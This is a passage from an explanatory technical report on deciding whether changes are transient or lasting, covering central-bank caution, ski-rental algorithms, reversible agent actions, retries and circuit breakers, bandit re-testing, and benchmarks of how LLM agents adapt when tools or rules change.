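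Uncertainty about the gap has no such effect. The agent can use the expected gap, as it did when it ordered 100 − 20p items. In these cases, it therefore doesn't need to add caution for doubt about whether the fall will last, because p already accounts for that doubt.

Brainard's result became popular with central bankers, who are often unsure how strongly interest rates affect prices. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Williams (2013), at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, made a similar case in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the result to decisions over time and finds that the agent should adjust gradually.

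### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) found that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it is unsure how persistent inflation is. Uncertainty about the other parameters in the model still called for a weaker response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the finding on persistence to Craine (1979).

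A small example shows why. Suppose an agent faces a problem of size 20 and can remove u of it today at a cost of u². Whatever remains does damage equal to its square today. It does the same damage again tomorrow if the problem is lasting, but disappears overnight if it is transient. The expected total is

u² + (20 − u)² + p(20 − u)²

and the best choice is u = 20(1 + p)/(2 + p), which is 12 when p is 0.5. Now suppose the agent knows that exactly half of the remaining problem will carry over. The average persistence is the same, but the best u is only 11.1. The uncertain case calls for more action because a problem that persists in full does four times as much damage tomorrow as one that has halved, and it does so half of the time.

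*The Monetary Policy Response to Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Tetlow, 2018) uses a small model of the economy in which policymakers think the parameter for inflation persistence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.76 and 1. Their best policy is to act as if it were about 0.94, above the average of 0.88, because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it. If they were unwilling to assign probabilities, they might prepare for the worst case, 1. Tetlow concludes that "sometimes the cautious response is a more aggressive response". *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) likewise recommends raising interest rates earlier in the euro area as insurance against more persistent inflation. By this reasoning, the Federal Reserve's doubts in 2021 about whether inflation would last were a reason to act sooner.

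Brainard and Söderström reach different answers because they consider different kinds of uncertainty. In the advertising example, the variance of the result is Vr², which grows as the agent does more. In the persistence example, tomorrow's variance is p(1 − p)(20 − u)², which grows with the amount the agent leaves undone. So the agent should ask whether doing more would make the outcome more or less predictable. Often it has both effects, and the answer then depends on which uncertainty is larger. The shop's standing order has neither effect, because its size doesn't change whether customers return.

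### When others expect caution

Brainard's formula also takes other people's behaviour as given. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows that a cautious central bank can defeat itself if the public knows it will be cautious.

Suppose a shock would raise inflation by 2 percentage points, and each extra point on the real interest rate (the rate after allowing for expected inflation) lowers inflation by one point on average. A bank that ignored its uncertainty would raise the real rate by 2 points and expect to hit its target. A bank with a Brainard fraction of 0.8 plans to raise it by only 1.6 points and accepts inflation 0.4 points above target. But if people foresee both the shock and the weak response, they expect higher inflation, which pushes inflation up further. The bank responds to that increase too, and people expect this response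 to be incomplete as well. The process settles with the real rate up by 2 points, as much as if the bank had ignored its uncertainty, and inflation still 0.5 points above target.

Brainard's advice holds if the shock comes as a surprise, because nobody can allow for the bank's caution in advance. The advice therefore depends on whether others can anticipate the response and adjust to it. Dupraz and colleagues suggest that a central bank should commit to responding fully to foreseen shocks, or that society should appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty. A shop could face a similar problem if a rival cut prices further because it expected the shop to react timidly.

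### Deciding without odds

A shop with no record of similar falls may have no useful estimate of p, but it can still limit how much worse it does than an agent with perfect foresight. Computer scientists study this as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis each day or buy them once.

The shop's contract doesn't quite fit, because cancelling does more harm if customers return, so suppose the supplier offers another deal. Surplus goods cost the shop 0.2 for each day that sales stay low. For a single fee of 2, equal to the cost of ten days of surplus, the supplier will take back the surplus for the rest of the contract and restore full deliveries free of charge when customers return. An LLM agent with a failing tool has a similar choice. It can keep retrying, which uses a few resources each time, or set up a replacement, which uses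 more resources but only once.

Count all costs in days of surplus, and let the fee be b, here 10. If the fall lasts x days, perfect foresight costs x or b, whichever is less. Now consider an agent that pays the fee at the start of day k, if sales are still low. Its worst luck is for the fall to end that same day, after it has paid k − 1 days of surplus and the whole fee. The ratio of its cost to the cost with perfect foresight is then

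(k − 1 + b) / min(k, b)

A longer wait lowers this ratio until k reaches b and raises it after that, so the ratio is lowest at k = b, where it is 2 − 1/b. Under this break-even rule, the agent pays the daily cost until one more day would bring the total to the fee, and then pays the fee. The shop would pay for nine days of surplus and then the fee on day 10, so it would pay at most 19 when perfect foresight would cost 10. For large b the ratio approaches 2, and no rule that fixes the day in advance can guarantee less. An agent that picks the day at random from a suitable distribution can reduce the expected ratio to about 1.58.

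This protection costs extra when reliable odds are available. With the shop's usual base rate and half-life, the best choice is to pay the fee at once, which costs 10, while the break-even rule costs about 11.6 on average.

### Adding a forecast

The agent may have a forecast of how long the fall will last but not know how reliable it is. Following the forecast gives a perfect result if it is correct, but can be disastrous if it is wrong. For example, a shop that expected a short fall and never paid the fee could keep paying for surplus goods until the contract ended.

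*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), first presented in 2018, combines the forecast with the break-even rule. The agent chooses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least b days, the agent pays the fee at the start of day λb. If the forecast is shorter, it waits until day b/λ. Both days are rounded up. The agent's cost is at most (1 + λ) times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most (1 + 1/λ) times that cost however wrong the forecast is. The table gives the results for the shop's fee.

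| λ | Day of payment after a forecast of 10 days or more | Day of payment after a shorter forecast | Highest ratio if the forecast is right | Highest ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trust) | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 1.2 | 6 |

Suppose the agent uses λ = 0.5 and receives a forecast of 30 days. It pays for four days of surplus and then the fee, for a total of 14. If the forecast is right, perfect foresight would have cost 10, so the ratio is 1.4. If the fall ends on day 5, perfect foresight would have cost 5, so the ratio is 2.8. A slightly wrong forecast does less harm, because the guarantee worsens gradually as the error grows.

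No rule that fixes the day in advance can avoid this trade-off. If it guarantees a ratio of 1 + λ when the forecast is right, its worst-case ratio when the forecast is wrong is at least 1 + 1/λ. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) credits this limit to several earlier papers. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows that an agent facing many such decisions can often use their outcomes to choose λ, and can even improve the forecasts at the same time.

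### Using a calibrated probability

An agent with a single trust parameter treats every forecast as equally reliable, although many forecasting systems give a separate probability for each case. *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) already used such probabilities in the ski-rental problem. Shen and colleagues develop a rule for calibrated probabilities.

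Let v be the probability that the fall will last more than b days. This isn't the persistence probability, since some transient falls also last that long. If the agent pays the fee after k days, with k less than b, the expected ratio is at most

1 + v(k/b) + (1 − v)(b/k)

The middle term covers a long fall, in which the k days of surplus were wasted, and the last term covers a short one, in which the fee may have been. The total is lowest at

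k = b × √((1 − v)/v)

where it is 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)). Waiting the full b days gives a bound of 1 + v instead, which is lower as long as v is below 0.8. The agent should therefore use the break-even rule up to v = 0.8 and pay sooner above that. At v = 0.9 it should pay the shop's fee after about 3.3 days. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the expected ratio is never more than 1.8. Shen and colleagues also prove that no rule that fixes the day from v alone can guarantee better for every pattern of durations.

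If the calibration is imperfect, the agent can include the largest error, α. The point at which it starts to pay early rises to (4 + 3α)/5, and the wait becomes

k = b × √((1 − v + α)/(v + α))

With v = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the wait increases from 3.3 days to 4.0. The allowance also caps the cost in any single case at about 5.6 times the lowest possible. An agent with α = 0 and v close to 1 would commit almost immediately and have hardly any protection.

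The rule can still ignore useful information. When a fall begins in the shop, v is 0.475, so an agent following the rule waits ten days, although paying at once is better given the full distribution of durations. One reason is that v doesn't capture how long the short falls last. Another is that the rule limits the expected ratio of the agent's cost to the cost with perfect foresight, while the shop wants to minimise its expected cost. An agent that has the full distribution should use it directly.

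Shen and colleagues compare their approach with conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. For a yes-or-no question, the set includes both answers unless one is nearly certain, so it often doesn't help the agent decide, whereas a calibrated 70% is still informative. But an LLM agent's stated confidence may not be calibrated, and the guarantee then requires a large α.

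### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Rule | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can choose any amount, and costs grow with the square of the error | Respond in proportion to p | Order 100 − 20p items |
| Gains and losses are proportional to the amount and small compared with capital | Commit fully above the break-even probability, or not at all | Cancel above 0.75 |
| Similar decisions recur, and a loss would take a large share of capital | Kelly stake | Stake 4p − 3 of capital |
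| The same, but p is a raw estimate that may be too high | Correct p and use full Kelly, or use fractional Kelly on the raw estimate, but not both | With both duration patterns equally likely, stake 6% on day 20 |
| The agent is unsure how well its action works | Brainard's smaller response | Buy 8 units of advertising instead of 10 |
| The agent is unsure whether a problem will persist, and acting now reduces what carries over | A stronger response than average persistence suggests | Not relevant to the standing order |
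| Others can foresee the response and exploit or amplify its weakness | Commit in advance to a full response | Match a rival's price cuts in full |
| The agent has no usable odds and can pay a small daily cost or one larger fee | Break-even rule | Pay the fee on day 10 |
| The same, with a forecast of unknown quality | Rule of Kumar and colleagues, with λ set by the worst ratio the agent can accept | With λ = 0.5, pay on day 5 or day 20 |
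| The same, with a calibrated probability that the fall will outlast the break-even date | Rule of Shen and colleagues | At v = 0.9, pay after 3.3 days |

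## Staging, reversing and checking again

A wrong cancellation costs the shop 60, but the agent can often reduce that loss. If the supplier agreed to suspend the contract instead, and a mistaken suspension cost only 10, the agent could justify acting for the same gain of 20 when the probability that the fall will last is 0.33, rather than 0.75. Under the one-shot rule, it could then act on the second day of a fall instead of after two weeks.

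### Pilot projects

Trying something on a small scale first can limit the harm from a mistake. Kwon and Lippman (2010), in *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating*, model a firm that runs a pilot to find out whether a project is good or bad. The pilot's profit averages h a year if the project is good and ℓ (a loss) if it is bad, but noise with standard deviation σ obscures the difference. At any moment the firm can continue the pilot, close it or pay k to expand. Closing and expanding are both irreversible. Their real-world example is the American steelmaker Nucor, which built a pilot plant for a new casting method in 1989 and began adding full plants in 1992.

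Let P be the firm's probability that the project is good. New results move P by amounts proportional to

((h − ℓ)/σ) × P(1 − P)

so the firm learns fastest when the two cases differ greatly compared with the noise, and when it is most unsure. The best policy has two thresholds. The firm expands when P rises to the upper one, closes the pilot when P falls to the lower one, and carries on in between.

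Suppose the pilot earns 1 a year if the project is good and loses 2 a year if it is bad. Expanding costs 10, after which a good project earns 4 a year and a bad one still loses 2. The interest rate is 10%, and the project is initially as likely to be good as bad. Kwon and Lippman's equations give these results.

| Noise (σ) | Close when P falls to | Expand when P reaches | Average length of the pilot in years |
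|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

Learning faster can make the firm decide more slowly. When σ falls from 30 to 5, the average pilot lengthens from six months to more than three years, because the firm learns enough to make waiting for stronger evidence worthwhile. When σ falls further, the firm learns so quickly that it soon reaches even very demanding thresholds. A quick decision can therefore mean either that the evidence was clear or that it was too noisy to be worth waiting for. This pattern only appears when the pilot loses money at even odds, as this one does. If the pilot paid for itself, the firm could afford to run it for a very long time when the results were noisy.

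The firm can also expand on weaker evidence if it can close the expanded plant later. In the example, if the plant must run forever, a mistaken expansion costs the 10 spent plus future losses worth 20, or 30 in total. If the firm can close the plant, the mistake costs little more than 10, and with σ = 1 the upper threshold falls from about 0.98 to about 0.96.

As in Tolonen-Weckström's model, the project itself never changes, so a pilot reveals how well something works but not how long conditions will last.

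### Which actions an agent can undo

Two papers classify the actions of AI agents by what it takes to undo them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a fifth, for actions that are hard to recover from, and suggests how freely an agent should act in each class.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example | Suggested policy |
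|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Exactly reversible | Restoring the earlier state | Creating a file | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, or effort without a clear limit | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
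| Irreversible | No remedy exists | Sending private data to outsiders | Never act without approval |

Zhai and colleagues study an agent whose user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their irreversibility cost principle assigns a cost to each earlier action that conflicts with the new instructions. The cost is zero for an action with no effect. For a reversible action, it is only the cost of reversal, which is usually small. A compensable action has a cost that no method can avoid once the agent has acted. After a conflicting irreversible action, the agent can no longer fully meet the new instructions.

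Even a more capable model can't unsend an email, so an agent has to plan for reversal before it acts, by using tools that allow it or leaving irreversible steps until last. This also matters when conditions change back. If an agent cancels a contract because customers have left, the cancellation becomes a problem if they return, just as it would if a new instruction required the contract.

Zhai and colleagues also work out how far back the agent should go. If undoing more steps always uses more resources, the agent should return to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. They tested this rule in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, using simulated tools on three kinds of task, such as arranging travel. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

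| Response to the new instructions | Average quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue under them without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know them from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and wasted far fewer steps, though it processed somewhat more text in total. Neither method did as well as an agent that knew the final instructions from the start.

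Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They classified 536 tools that AI agents can use and labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are still drafts. When one of the two researchers rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the labels and 67 were stricter.

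Their recovery experiments show how an undo command can destroy later work. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and the agent's change had to be undone. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept that work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where both had changed the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. An agent that relies on undoing should therefore save the earlier state before it acts, and check for later changes before it restores anything.

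### Retries and circuit breakers

When a service stops responding, the simplest standard engineering procedure is to retry with growing delays. The agent might wait 1 second after the first failure, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. If calls themselves take no time, it retries 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the first failure. If the fault ends t seconds after that failure, the agent discovers this by 2t + 1 seconds at the latest. An hour's outage takes 12 retries, compared with 3,600 for an agent that tries every second. The schedule suits an agent that doesn't know how long faults last, because it checks often while a quick recovery is likely and less often afterwards.

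The agent should also cap the delay, limit the number of retries, and vary each delay at random so that many callers don't all retry at once, as Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends. If a request passes through five layers of services and each layer tries three times, a failing database at the bottom receives 243 calls (3⁵) instead of one, which may keep it from recovering. Amazon therefore usually retries at only one layer.

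A circuit breaker handles faults that may last longer. It is a small program between the agent and the service, and Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states:

1. Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set period, it opens.
2. Open: every call fails immediately without reaching the service, while a timer runs.
3. Half-open: when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial calls through as a probe. If enough of them succeed in a row, it closes and resets the count. If any fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

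Retrying makes sense while a fault is probably transient, and the breaker stops the retries once that becomes doubtful. The half-open state prevents a wrong judgment from becoming permanent. The timer has to suit the fault. If it is too long, calls keep failing after the service has recovered, and if it is too short, the breaker keeps switching between states. Microsoft suggests starting with a few seconds and moving to a few minutes if the fault continues. If an error message gives the expected delay, the breaker can use that delay instead.

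Amazon is less enthusiastic about circuit breakers because it finds them hard to test and they can add considerably to recovery time. It prefers to give each caller a limited stock of retries and, once those are used up, let the caller retry only at a fixed rate.

### Checking before trying again

These procedures can do harm when a call has an outside effect, such as a payment, because a timeout can mean either that the request never arrived or that the server carried it out but its reply was lost.

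*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a safer procedure. After an unclear failure, the agent waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists. If the result exists, the agent stops. If it is missing, the agent retries with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and act on it only once. If the check is inconclusive, the agent waits and checks again. The check has to cover the whole result because an invoice, for example, may exist but lack its amount.

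They compared this with immediate retries in 300 simulated runs of an agent built on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent them, and other faults occurred.

| Task and fault level | Success with immediate retries | Success with checks first | Runs with duplicates, immediate retries | Runs with duplicates, checks first |
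|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 runs. Four of the six reductions in duplicates are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other two just miss it. Success rates alone would have hidden most of the problem in the invoice task, where the agent usually reached the right final state but often wrote the same record twice.

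A separate test suggests that the check matters more than the retry. Agents that retried immediately succeeded in about 58% of runs. Those that checked, then retried if necessary, succeeded in about 72%, and those that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80%. The last two results are too close to rank with confidence, but each retry adds another chance of a fault.

The experiment doesn't show how often agents retry blindly on their own, because the comparison agent was instructed to retry blindly and leave out the keys. The checks were also written by hand for two tasks, and a real service may show out-of-date information for a while after a change.

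### Options the agent no longer uses

An agent that has stopped using a tool has to try it again to find out whether it has recovered. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with always choosing the best option at the time. Algorithms with low regret in stable conditions try poor options less and less often, so the number of tries grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the number of tries is 10 times the natural logarithm, the agent tries a poor option about 92 times in the first 10,000 rounds but only 7 more times in the next 10,000. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) shows that a change detector that uses only the rewards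 from these choices could need most of the period to notice an improvement.

The usual remedy is to schedule re-tests. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a change detector and any good algorithm for stable conditions. With N options and a test frequency α, the agent tries every option once at the start of each cycle of N/α rounds, then uses the algorithm for stable conditions for the rest of the cycle. With 10 options and α = 5%, that means 10 test rounds in every 200. If the detector finds a change in any option, the agent discards what it has learned and restarts with a higher α, because an environment that has changed often will probably change again.

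If there are C changes in T rounds, the regret is at most about

√((C + 1) × T)

for many kinds of bandit problem, leaving out constants and logarithms. Three changes therefore double the bound for a stable environment. Four times as many rounds also double it, so the average loss per round shrinks over time if changes stay rare. The proof requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect data before and after each one.

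Such bounds describe growth over very long periods, so they are a poor guide to choosing settings for short ones. With 10 options and 50,000 rounds, the length of the simulated experiments, the paper's formula for α would make the first cycle last about 166,000 rounds, and the agent would never reach its second set of tests. The version used in the experiments with a finite set of options also monitored the ordinary algorithm's choices, which must have supplied much of the evidence. This version did better than its rivals, especially when changes were rare. Restarts worked well when conditions drifted slowly instead of jumping, but when the drift was fast, a method that gradually forgets old data did better in two of three kinds of problem.

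An agent that restarts must relearn what it knew, so it does worse for a while. Some older methods restart at fixed times, whether or not anything has changed. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead compares the expected rewards of restarting and carrying on. Suppose an agent now earns 60 a week, has earned 100 a week at its best, and would earn only 20 in the week it spends relearning. With n weeks left, restarting brings 20 + 100(n − 1) and carrying on brings 60n, so restarting is better only if more than two weeks remain. The estimate for restarting could be too optimistic, because the agent may no longer be able to earn 100 a week after a lasting change.

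### Reacting only to changes that matter

Many changes don't require a new decision. If the second-best tool gets worse, for example, the agent should keep using the best one. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) proves a regret bound in which a change counts only if a different option becomes best. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) proposes re-testing less often as time passes after a restart, and includes a rule for ignoring alarms when the best option is still the same.

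Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, go further and ignore some changes in the best option if they are brief enough. In their definition, an option becomes unsafe when its total shortfall against the best option over some stretch of n rounds reaches

√(K × n)

where K is the number of options and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A significant shift occurs only when every option has become unsafe at some point since the last shift. If one of two options falls behind by δ per round, its shortfall after n rounds is nδ, which reaches the limit after 2/δ² rounds. An option that falls 0.1 behind can therefore stay there for about 200 rounds before it becomes unsafe, and one that falls 0.2 behind for about 50. This gives the agent a dividing line between transient and lasting changes that depends on how much harm they do.

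The algorithm drops options that appear unsafe, but brings them back for replays of different lengths at random times. Frequent short replays detect large differences, and small ones are detected by longer replays, which are rarer. The agent restarts only when it has dropped every option. The regret bound again grows with the square root of the number of changes, but counts only significant shifts. If only 3 of 100 changes are significant, the main term is about a fifth of what it would be if all 100 counted. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be.

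### What staging costs

Caution takes time and attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent under a rule that requires approval for any action that can't be exactly reversed. Of 770 harmless tasks that the agent had completed successfully, only 119 would have gone through without an interruption. Demanding more evidence before leaving a trusted option does not always help. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (2026) tested a threshold that limits the chance of wrongly leaving a default, and found that the threshold did not lower regret in simulated changing environments.

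Small steps can also add up to an irreversible one. An agent that cuts its order by 5% each week may be able to reverse any single cut, but after ten cuts the supplier may have given the capacity to someone else. The agent should therefore assess the total as one commitment. Waghmare and Sufi's software applies this idea to data. Once an agent has read something that may be private, the software treats any later message to an unapproved outside address as irreversible, even if reading and sending would each have been acceptable alone.

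An agent may switch too often when its steps are reversible. If suspending and restarting a contract costs 2 each time, doing so ten times costs 20, as much as a lasting fall would have. Setting separate thresholds for acting and for going back helps prevent this, as it does for a firm entering and leaving a market. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, for instance if the right to cancel expires while the agent is still running tests.

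### A staged plan for the shop

Suppose the supplier will suspend the surplus deliveries for up to 30 days for a fee of 1, and restart them free of charge whenever the shop asks. The agent could then proceed as follows:

1. When the detector raises its alarm, on about day 10, check the tills and stock records for errors and look for a known cause. Cut the next day's order of perishable goods, which the agent can raise again a day later.
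2. Suspend the surplus deliveries instead of cancelling the contract. If the request times out, look up the state of the contract before sending it again.
3. Keep testing for a recovery. A shop that stocks only 80 items can never sell 100, so order the full amount on two days a week and record the days when the shop sells out.
4. If a run of good days shows that customers have returned, restart the deliveries.
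5. If sales are still low on day 40, when the suspension ends, update the persistence probability and decide whether to cancel.

With a half-life of five days, the persistence probability on day 40 is 0.99, so the agent should cancel. If it can tell each day whether the fall has ended, the whole plan is worth about 12.4 per fall on day 10, compared with 9.4 for waiting until day 33 and cancelling without a suspension. The suspension stops most of the losses from waiting, so the agent can make the irreversible decision later, with better evidence.

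If transient falls follow the heavy-tailed pattern instead, the probability that the fall is lasting is only 0.79 on day 40. With 75 days left on the contract, cancelling would gain 15 if the fall is lasting and lose 60 if it isn't. The break-even probability is therefore 0.80, so the agent should keep the contract.

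## How LLM agents respond to change

The agent in the shop has a detector, a base rate and a known cost for each mistake, but an LLM agent usually has only a text record of its actions and their results. From that it must work out whether conditions have changed and how long the change will last. To test this, researchers change something without telling the agent and watch how it responds. Most of these tests use a lasting change, so they can show whether an agent reacts too little but not whether it reacts too much.

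### Reversal learning

The simplest test is the reversal-learning task from psychology, in which one of two options is better until the advantage switches to the other. Wang and colleagues had three models play a version for 250 rounds at a time. In each round, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins. The better planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, except in neutral phases, when both won 50%. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the better planet might change several times and could still lose, but not when it would change. A phase ended once at least seven of the model's last ten choices were right, or after 16 rounds.

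The models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins but seldom left one after a loss. The table gives the results when the game picked each new phase at random.

| Player | Switches after a loss | Rounds spent on the old choice after a change | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

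Staying after a loss can be reasonable, since even the better planet loses one round in five, but in this game it leads to many lost rounds. A player who stayed after every win and switched after every loss would win about 145 rounds.

Total wins do not show most of the models' rigidity. Gemini won almost as often as people did, although it kept to old choices more than three times as long. One reason is that totals have little room to vary in this game. Choosing at random would win 125 rounds on average, because the two planets' chances of winning always average 50%. When the phases followed a fixed cycle instead, Gemini won 126 rounds, GPT-5.2 won 120 and DeepSeek won 84. A player can do worse than chance because a phase ends quickly when the player is right but can last up to 16 rounds when the player is wrong.

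The third column may overstate the rigidity somewhat. With random phases, one planet is sometimes better, then neither is, then the same planet is better again. Keeping the old choice is correct during such a transient change. By the paper's definition, about a quarter of the changes behind this column are transient. This could explain why all three models kept to old choices longer with random phases than in the fixed cycle, yet won more. But even in the fixed cycle, where every change was a true reversal, GPT-5.2 and Gemini took about seven rounds to abandon the old choice.

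To look for causes, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices. It gives each planet a value Q, and after each round the value of the chosen planet moves part of the way towards the outcome r, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

new Q = Q + η × (r − Q)

The fraction η works like the gain in Muth's rule, except that it can differ between wins and losses. The probability of choosing planet E over planet V is then

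1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_E − Q_V)))

so a player with a high β almost always picks whichever planet currently looks better. With random phases, DeepSeek's η for losses was only 0.03, so bad news hardly changed its estimates. Gemini learned from losses as fast as from wins, but its β was 8.5, compared with 1.3 for people. If one planet's value is ahead by 0.5, a β of 8.5 means choosing it 99% of the time, while a β of 1.3 means choosing it 66% of the time.

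Based on these numbers, which only summarise behaviour, models may become similarly rigid either by ignoring losses or by committing too firmly to the option they currently favour, so one remedy may not fix both. For models that ignore losses, Wang and colleagues suggest prompts or training that make the model explain what a loss implies about the current state, but they did not test this.

### When a tool silently stops working

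Psychologists also use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the idea to agents with tools. The agent schedules meetings over 90 turns and can look up free times with three groups of tools that all do the same job. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a bare failure message. Which group works can change after turns 15, 40 and 65.

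At the last two of these points, Ye copies the session and continues it in three ways: a group that worked earlier starts working again, a different group takes over, or nothing changes. The third is a control that shows how the agent behaves without a change.

For each period, Ye measures the share of the agent's lookups that go to the working group, then multiplies the shares together. An agent that always calls the working group and one other group scores ½ for one period and ¼ for two, even if it completes every task. The table shows the scores up to turn 65, and how often each agent completed its task after the working group changed to one that had never worked before.

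| Model | Score with no change | Score when an earlier group returns | Score when a new group takes over | Tasks completed with the new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 39% |

GPT-5.5 scores low even when nothing changes, because it calls several groups in the same turn. Without the control, it would therefore look like the less adaptable of the first two models. Calling several groups at once uses extra calls but usually gets the task done, and Ye points out that it can be sensible when tools are unreliable. DeepSeek's score halves when the working group changes, which is much clearer evidence of under-reaction.

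In one session, DeepSeek kept using the group that had worked at the start, through two changes. It noted that all its lookups had failed, took a meeting time from a tool for comparing time zones, drafted the message and finished. It did much the same for the next 25 turns and never tried another group. Agents generally found it easier to return to a group that had worked before than to try one that never had.

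Ye also tried a more informative error message, which described the tool as temporarily unavailable. It barely changed the scores of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, although Ye ran only a few sessions. The wording may have discouraged switching, because an agent that believed the message had a reason to keep trying the broken group, even though a group that stopped working stayed broken for at least 25 turns.

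A different prompt greatly improved the stronger models' scores. It told the agent to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch to another group as soon as that tool failed. GPT-5.5's mean score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32, and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15. The two stronger models evidently could switch but often did not unless told to.

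However, this prompt contains the answer to the test. The working group never fails by chance, so a single failure always means a lasting change. If a good tool failed on 5% of calls, an agent following the prompt would abandon it about once every 20 calls. With three groups, it might then make two failed calls before returning. Two failed calls matter little for a calendar lookup, but switching after one failure would do serious damage if it meant cancelling a contract. Ye suggests adding chance failures to future versions.

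The way tools were described also affected how many groups of them agents called. In separate tests, Ye described the groups either as rival providers or as parts of one service. Agents called fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 comparisons when the groups were described as rivals. In a cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups to calling about one, and its score rose from 0.00 to 0.28. Gemini also narrowed its choice, but to a group that wasn't working.

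### When the rules change

A failed call shows the agent that something is wrong, but in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the only sign of a change is that the same decisions start to bring worse results. The agent sees batches of cases, for example from finance or health care, each described by several numbers. For each case it picks one of four actions, from mild to strong, and a hidden rule determines which is best. Before each batch, the agent may test cases of its own design. Partway through, the test replaces one factor in the rule with another and reverses the effect of a second factor.

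A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 100 means it always picks the best action. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 53 and GPT-6 Luna 35. The six models that had learned something before the change dropped by an average of 27 points in the first batch after it. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since no agent can respond to a change before seeing evidence of it. But in the last two batches, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

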